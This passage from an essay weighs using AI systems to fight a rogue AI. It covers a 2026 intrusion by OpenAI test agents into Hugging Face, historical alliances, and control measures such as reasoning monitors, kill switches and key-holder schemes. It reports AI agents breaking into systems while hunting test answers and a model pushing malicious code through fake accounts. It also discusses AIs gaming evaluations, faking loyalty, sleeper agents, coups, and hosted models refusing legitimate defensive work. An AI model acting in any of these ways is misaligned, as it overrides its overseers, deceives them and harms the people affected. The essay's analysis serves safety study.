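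The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran it on its own infrastructure, so the attack data, including the credentials it contained, never left the company. An earlier article, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis.

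Much of the defence was ordinary security work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials on a large scale and rebuilding systems from clean copies among the measures that worked, along with the AI analysis. Rob T. Lee, one of its authors and a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The attackers had left behind test code that looked just like malicious software, so starting afresh was safer than trying to tell them apart.

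### Who controls the defender

In Vermeer's dilemma, restrictions might leave an AI too weak to win. The hosted models were probably strong enough for Hugging Face's task, but the restrictions kept them from attempting it. They were under the control of their developers, not the people under attack. A filter that checks only the text of a request must either allow a piece of malicious code from both the victim and the attacker or block it from both.

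A government can also cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July (Quartz, 2026). A resistance that relied on such models could suddenly lose them, as South Vietnam lost its supply of fuel and shells, and might not survive the few weeks until access returned.

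The model that did help came from a rival country, China. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of it. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. In a war against a rogue AI, a backdoor would be dangerous whoever had put it there, because the AI could find it and turn the defenders' own model against them.

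Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2, so Hugging Face could use it without asking permission, as Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini. Z.ai made no decision to help. The model was therefore more like the rifles that Menelik bought from European suppliers than the fleet that France sent to Yorktown. Z.ai could not withdraw the model during the defence, but it had not committed to helping further if the model proved too weak.

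Hugging Face controlled the tool it used, so it could act before it knew who was attacking. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, the international response depended heavily on whom the players blamed, but a company can close a security hole and replace stolen credentials whoever the intruder is. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Until then, OpenAI could have switched the attackers off but did not know it was running them.

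The case is weaker evidence on whether an AI could defeat a rogue AI. GLM-5.2 read records after the company had detected the intrusion, and it did not pursue the agents or enter anyone else's machines. The agents were also looking for test answers, not power. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the attacker issued a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI trying to win a war could have erased the records, or planted text in them to mislead any model that read them.

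More hopefully, the defenders managed without a model as strong as the attackers'. Forlini cites reports that the defenders' GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.5, while the attackers included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable research model. An investigator may need less skill than an intruder, since much of the evidence is on the investigator's own machines. Lee also recommends setting traps with false credentials and decoy systems, which agents cannot easily tell from real ones. Defenders can set these traps using knowledge of their own network, without a superior AI, though a more capable intruder might learn to avoid them. An AI hunting a rogue AI on unfamiliar machines would have neither advantage.

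### Vetted access and models kept ready

Developers could solve part of the refusal problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme in February, five months before the attack. According to OpenAI, approved defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or look for security flaws, but OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the scheme only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

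Vetted access expanded in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, many of whom had faced frequent refusals. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement that also lets approved security firms use OpenAI's models to protect their customers, but not hand over the models themselves. A small company could thus get help without seeking approval itself, as long as its security firm could still reach OpenAI.

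Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October, has three levels of access. The lowest covers incident response and is open to both individuals and organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a victim who applied at the first alert might wait through half of a similar attack. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The process relies on identity documents and business records, so a rogue AI with human helpers or a front company might pass as a defender.

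Lee advises testing a suitable open-weight model before any attack, rather than counting on an exception process as a fallback. Hugging Face likewise recommends having a model ready on one's own machines. In the war that Vermeer imagines, a local model would also work during an internet shutdown, when defenders couldn't reach a hosted one. But a local model needs expensive hardware and people who know how to use it, and defenders would have to replace it regularly as attackers improved.

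Many small organisations cannot afford that. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a programme for water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks and others with few resources. The programme could help them repair their software before an attack, but during one, organisations without their own model would still depend on OpenAI or a security firm to stay online and keep giving them access.

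### Scientist AI

In a February 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to separate understanding from action. It is the idea behind LawZero's guardrail. One part of the system would develop theories to explain what it observed, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain it was. Vermeer lists the proposal as a way to prevent an AI from going rogue, not as a way to fight one.

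A system that only answers questions might still be useful in a fight. It could in principle do most of what GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, which amounted to answering questions such as what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched. Defenders could then make it very capable without giving it the means to break into anything.

Deleting a rogue AI requires acting on the answers. If people do this, the defence can move only as fast as they can. If a program does it automatically, the program and the system that gives the answers together form an agent, which people again have to worry about controlling. The guardrail is a middle course, because it would block a hunter's action only if the estimated chance of harm was above a set limit.

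The limit is hard to set. If a hunter took 10,000 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, an average of ten would cause it. With a limit of one in a million, the expected number of harmful actions would be at most 0.01. But the guardrail might then forbid the hunter to touch any machine whose purpose was unclear, and a rogue AI could hide on those machines. Better risk estimates would ease this problem by allowing more safe actions at the same limit, but the guardrail would have to assess attacks unlike any it had encountered.

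### Changes after the attack

OpenAI's largest changes were to how it controls its own agents. It paused part of its training for two weeks and began to isolate its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of the private reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may work less well against a new kind of misconduct.

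OpenAI also found that models in the same hacking test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that fairly simple measures can restrain current models a great deal. People would also need to know how much of a hunter/killer AI's ability to fight remained under such measures.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, because the July agents went to such lengths to avoid giving up. This could make that trade-off harder, since a hunter trained this way would be safer but might abandon a search that a more persistent one would finish. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents without authority, which would be useful in a hunter because a rogue AI would surely try to give it orders.

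OpenAI initially gave full access to the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, only to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Forlini presents this as an improvement in refusing inappropriate requests, but also reports that Astra might refuse to help people with legitimate security work. Defenders outside the group could therefore be in the position Hugging Face was in.

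### The case against releasing unrestricted models

Delangue draws the opposite lesson from the attack. He argues that attackers already use agents without guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. His company's business depends on open models, but that does not make the argument wrong. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

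The main objection is that a model able to help any defender can also help any attacker. Under the right conditions, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight, and in one of OpenAI's tests it found and used two. If a developer published the weights of such a model, it could not take them back, and users could train away the model's refusals. Attackers could use it the same day, before slower firms had fixed their software.

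Wide release could also make a takeover more likely. A rogue AI could run copies of a published model on stolen machines and retrain them to help it. People with good intentions might release their own hunters, as Welchia's author did, and lose control of them. Hugging Face cautions that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Sacks's argument is strong for abilities that are already public. A hosted model that refuses to read an attack log does little to stop attackers who can have GLM-5.2 read it instead. The argument is much weaker for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Restricting those gives defenders time, though perhaps not much, since OpenAI warned in August that many other models, including open ones, would soon match what its agents had done. The delay is worth most if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the restricted models find.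 OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws that Astra discovered to the software's maintainers.

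## What an AI ally could cost

If an AI ally were strong enough to beat a rogue AI, people would still have to live with it afterwards. Some human allies of resistance movements stayed on as rulers, and others made peace without asking the people they had armed. An AI ally could do either. It could also fake its loyalty from the beginning, or serve a company or a head of state instead of the people it protected.

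### An ally that will not leave

Niccolò Machiavelli, who had organised a militia for Florence, warned against borrowed armies in chapter 13 of *The Prince* (c. 1513). He argued that a ruler who relies on "auxiliaries", troops sent by another ruler, is ruined if they lose and becomes their prisoner if they win. He thought them more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else. One of his examples was a Byzantine emperor who brought Ottoman soldiers to Europe to fight in a civil war. In 1354, after an earthquake broke the walls of Gallipoli, the Ottomans occupied the town and refused to leave, and a century later they took Constantinople.

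Thousands of copies of one AI model would be at least as united as an auxiliary army. Machiavelli advised preferring to lose with one's own troops over winning with someone else's, but that is little use to people who expect to lose everything. His advice is also too pessimistic as a general rule. Rochambeau's army went home after Yorktown, partly because France had to supply it across an ocean and the Americans had an army of their own. An AI defender, however, would already be running on its client's machines and would not depend on such a distant supply line.

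Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico, lost its independence through its alliance with the Spaniards. The Aztec Empire had surrounded it and cut off its trade in salt and cotton. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him, failed to destroy his force, and then joined him. The next summer the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but sheltered them instead, reportedly in return for promises of land, plunder and freedom from tribute. Tenochtitlan fell a year later to an army in which the Tlaxcalans and other Indigenous allies far outnumbered the Spaniards.

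Tlaxcala then became subject to the Spanish crown. It kept its own council and some privileges that its neighbours lacked, but it had to pay tribute in maize, and epidemics killed most of its people within a century. Its leaders had asked Cortés for terms when he could not survive without them, which was the best time to ask. But he could not bind the king, and by the time his promises were supposed to be kept, Spain no longer needed Tlaxcala. Its leaders spent decades petitioning the king to honour them.

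The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, turned such dependence into a system. Under the "subsidiary alliances" that its governor-general Richard Wellesley promoted from 1798, an Indian ruler paid for Company troops on his territory but did not command them. He could deal with other powers only through the Company. The troops protected him from his other enemies, but if he fell behind with the payments, the Company took land. The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, gave up about half of his territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856, citing misgovernment. Hyderabad also lost land, but its dynasty stayed on the throne until 1948.

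A modern government could end up in Awadh's position without signing anything. It might gradually hand over its network defence because an AI was better at it, while its own specialists retired or lost practice. Suppose it values security at 100, and without the AI it would have an 80 per cent chance of holding off a rogue AI. It would lose 20 on average by dismissing its AI, so it would be better off accepting any demand smaller than that. If its chance of coping alone fell to 30 per cent after ten years, the AI could demand up to 70. Winning the war might not end the dependence, since nobody could be sure that the last copy of the rogue was gone. A defending AI that wanted to keep its position could leave a few copies running, or report attacks that had never happened.

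AI companies are already handing over some important work to AI systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained, among other things, that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei regarded this as ordinary business. The figure does not measure how easily people could take the work back, which is what would matter if an AI were defending humanity.

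### A false ally

In October 1807 Spain agreed to let Napoleon's troops cross its territory to attack Portugal. He sent more than the treaty allowed. The following February, French soldiers at Pamplona started a snowball fight outside the citadel, and while the Spanish guards watched, other French soldiers seized the gate. The French took more fortresses by similar tricks, and within months Napoleon had put his brother on the Spanish throne. The Spanish government had some warning, because an army that size cannot hide its numbers or the direction of its march.

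A false AI ally might give no such warning. It could behave perfectly for years because it would lose little by waiting. Past patrons could not feign loyalty so well, because their governments leaked and their ministers quarreled in front of ambassadors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to rule out this danger for the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. If Anthropic has missed it, the report rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

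In October METR published an outside opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

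If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, that is no longer a reason to trust it as an ally once it is strong enough to fight a rogue AI. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

METR's other work in 2026 gives little reason to expect that AI systems' weakness will protect people for long. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, which would run without the company's permission.

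More testing may not help much if the models know they are being watched. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Newer models did better after Claude Mythos 5 posted malicious code on GitHub during the British safety test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being tested.

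Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, and a loyal AI passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If a disloyal AI passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass cuts the chance that the AI is disloyal to about 1 per cent. If a disloyal AI usually recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass cuts that chance only to about 9 per cent. Repeating the test would provide almost no further evidence if the AI recognised the same clues each time.

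A government might also have to judge an AI ally while its maker keeps evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment was about the pace of research, not loyalty. Anthropic's reason is understandable, and secrecy would be just as understandable in a war, when publishing details of a defender could also help the enemy.

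### A peace on someone else's terms

An honest ally may still stop fighting before its client wants to. In May 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement against French rule in Vietnam, captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu. At the peace conference in Geneva, its delegates first proposed dividing the country around the 13th parallel, which would have given them most of it. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pressed them to settle for the 17th. China wanted to keep American forces away from its border and to rebuild its economy. The settlement promised elections throughout Vietnam in 1956, but South Vietnam's government refused to hold them, and the country stayed divided until 1975. The Viet Minh's leaders also feared American intervention, so they might have made the same compromise without the pressure.

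The Afghan fighters took no part in negotiating the 1988 Geneva Accords. Pakistan and the Soviet-backed government in Kabul signed the accords, and the United States and the Soviet Union acted as guarantors. The accords included a timetable for the Soviet withdrawal but did not settle who would govern Afghanistan. The fighters rejected them and were able to continue the war because they held much of the countryside and the Americans and Pakistanis kept supplying them.

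The Iraqi Kurds, led by Mustafa Barzani, were fighting the government in Baghdad. Iran gave them artillery and refuge, and the United States gave them covert aid. On 6 March 1975 the shah of Iran and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, agreed to settle a dispute over the two countries' river border. Iran stopped its help at once, and the revolt collapsed within weeks. The Pike Committee, a congressional inquiry, later found that the shah and the United States had wanted the Kurds to wear Iraq down but had not wanted them to win, and had not told them this.

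An AI faction that helped humans against a rival could have the same motive as the shah. It might supply enough computing power to keep the rival busy but not enough for humans to win, then stop helping when the rival offered it something better. The misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* make a similar bargain with each other. AIs could also negotiate such a truce in minutes, before any human knew about the talks. Past clients have usually had at least a few days' warning, and the Viet Minh could argue with Zhou in person.

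An aligned ally could cause a milder version of the problem by caring about people in a way they had not agreed to. Suppose a truce would save every human life but permanently leave a rogue AI with half of the world's resources, while fighting on would give people an 80 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Reasonable people would disagree about which to choose because they differ on how much risk is worth taking, and greater intelligence would not settle that. People could let the ally negotiate but insist that only humans sign. They would then make the formal decision themselves, though most of what they knew about the war would come from the ally.

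### An ally with an owner

King Leopold II of Belgium won international support for his Congo Free State, which he controlled personally from 1885, partly by promising to fight the slave trade. His army defeated the Swahili-Arab slave traders of the eastern Congo in a war that began in 1892. The same army forced villagers, who had no protection from Leopold, to gather rubber for the state's profit, and its soldiers killed or mutilated many people when villages delivered too little.

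AI defenders would have owners too, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed nobody else. The leaders of an AI company could keep its strongest model to themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's machines. They might not need many of those machines, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

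The report also describes how a chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would then help to train its successors, until one of them was running military robots. The robots could pass every safety check and still take part in a coup. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. An inspector with weaker tools than the company's would find such a goal especially hard to detect.

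A war against a rogue AI would make all of this easier to justify. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. People under attack would have even less time to write that rule. Human forces offer some protection because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed soon afterwards. An AI would refuse only if someone had trained it to and nobody had since removed that training.

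Some critics conclude that research on controlling AI is itself dangerous, because reliable AI would free dictators from depending on people who might deceive or betray them. Stalin could never be certain of his subordinates, and East Germany's secret police depended on informers who might lie or change sides. But an AI nobody can control does not spread power among people, because it may take the power for itself. Forethought adds that plotters might succeed with an AI that only seemed loyal and then lose power to it. The critics have a stronger case against particular kinds of research. A method that makes an AI obey any order is more useful to a dictator than one that shows an AI to be dangerous or makes it put the law above its owner.

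### Humans as the weaker principal

Economists have a general theory for such problems, in which one person, the principal, gives a job to another, the agent, who has their own interests and knows more about the work. A car owner, for instance, cannot easily tell whether a mechanic is honest before choosing one, or whether the mechanic replaced the brakes. The usual remedies are to choose carefully, check the work, and pay or punish according to the result.

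The political scientist Idean Salehyan used principal-agent theory to describe foreign support for rebels as a state delegating a war to them. The state saves its own soldiers, but the rebels may use its weapons for their own purposes. Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham added that a rebel movement gives up some of its independence when it accepts help. In a later study, Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood examined how foreign sponsorship affects civilians. Rebels with foreign money depend less on local people, so they have less reason to treat them well. The study found that democratic sponsors with strong human rights lobbies did more to prevent abuse, and that abuse was worse when rebels had several sponsors, because no single sponsor could restrain them.

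The patron in these wars is the principal and the stronger party. It cannot see everything the rebels do, but it can cut off their money. Humans with an AI defender would also be the principal, because they would give the orders, but they would be the weaker party. They would struggle to see what the AI was doing, as a patron does, and they would also depend on it, as rebels depend on a patron. Salehyan's findings on civilians are a further warning, because an AI defender that did not need people's labour would have as little reason to treat people well as rebels who live on foreign money.

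### Remedies and what they give up

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose a government has three AI allies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being disloyal. The chance that all three are disloyal is only 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single ally. Having more allies helps only if the loyal ones can restrain a disloyal one. The government would also have to pay for several systems that might each be weaker than a single combined one, and stop them from sharing information even when it could help them all fight.

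More AI defenders would also mean more people who own AIs. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AIs as capable as humans will follow their owners' orders, because owners like power and because obedience looks easier to train than good values. If many people had such AIs, and each AI could secretly improve itself, the first owner to attack would probably win, and the most ruthless owner would be likely to attack first. If each owner had a 2 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of ten years without an attack would be about 55 per cent with three owners and about 13 per cent with ten.

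A reader objected that if a first strike were decisive, a well-meaning owner could use that advantage to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The post's author replied that decent people would hesitate longer before taking a violent step. That seems right, though the numbers could be much better if the owners could watch each other. The post suggests that people could survive a few government-controlled superintelligences, at least for a time. Giving many governments joint control of a single AI would avoid a contest between owners, but it could recreate the problem that Salehyan and his colleagues found with multiple sponsors.

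Another remedy is to limit the ally's job and how long it lasts. For about three centuries, the Romans appointed a dictator in some emergencies, with sweeping powers for one task and normally for no more than six months. The arrangement broke down when Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later held it for life. Both commanded armies loyal to them. A time limit on an AI defender would also work only if someone else could enforce it.

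The defender would also have to respect the limits even when they hindered its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs of the British test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so it may behave better in ordinary use. But a defender that hunted a rogue AI would also need internet access and permission to hack, so narrower limits would bring back Vermeer's dilemma.

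Humans could also keep control of the electricity and chips. Power stations could have switches that only a person can operate, and the defender's chips could stop working unless officials renewed their permission every week. The rogue AI would then try to attack the officials. Suppose seven officials each hold a key. If four must agree to keep the defender running, the rogue AI can disarm it by cutting off four of them. If the rule is instead that four must agree to stop it, the defender can stay in power by winning over four. Whoever controlled enough keys could use the defender in a coup, so the officials should come from different institutions and perhaps different countries, even though that would slow them down.

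A switch to turn off an AI ally is useful only if people can manage without the AI. They would need specialists who could run hospitals, banks and power grids without it, and regular exercises with it turned off. Both would cost money, and the exercises would weaken the defences while they lasted. Governments would be tempted to cancel these preparations after a few quiet years. Without them, a threat to dismiss the AI would be no more believable than the same threat from the ruler of Awadh.

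### When a risky ally is better than none

Finland accepted a dangerous ally in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had invaded it in 1939 and taken about a tenth of its territory. From 1941 Finland fought beside Nazi Germany, and German weapons helped the Finns stop a Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944. That June President Risto Ryti promised the Germans in his own name that Finland would not make a separate peace. He resigned in August, and his successor signed an armistice with the Soviet Union in September. The Finns then had to drive out German troops, who burned much of Lapland as they retreated. Finland tied itself to a murderous regime and lost territory again, but it remained an independent democracy. It could change course because its army had stayed under Finnish command.

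Whether such a risk is worth taking depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of defeating a rogue AI alone and a 70 per cent chance with a loyal AI ally. If betrayal would be as bad as defeat, they should accept the ally unless its chance of betraying them is above about 86 per cent. If their chances are 60 per cent alone and 80 per cent with a loyal ally, that limit falls to 25 per cent. Desperate people can therefore be right to accept an ally they would have been foolish to trust earlier. This makes the Tlaxcalans' choice easier to understand, since a powerful enemy already surrounded them.

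The calculation changes if people build the defender before any attack, because it could then betray them even if no rogue AI ever appeared. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack, and people would again have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it alone and 70 per cent with help. Their overall chance of keeping control is then 82 per cent without a defender and 94 per cent with a perfectly loyal one. The defender is worth building only if its chance of betrayal is below about 13 per cent. An AI more likely to betray people than that could still be a sensible choice in the middle of a losing war.

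This conflicts with the advice to recruit an ally early, while people still have something to offer. One compromise is to start early on defences that pose no risk of betrayal, such as repaired software, air filters and machines that work offline, and to agree on the terms of an alliance before giving the ally any power. People could also train and test a strong defender, then keep its weights on disconnected storage until they need it. The defender could do no harm while stored, but it would become outdated, and people would have to notice an attack in time to switch it on.
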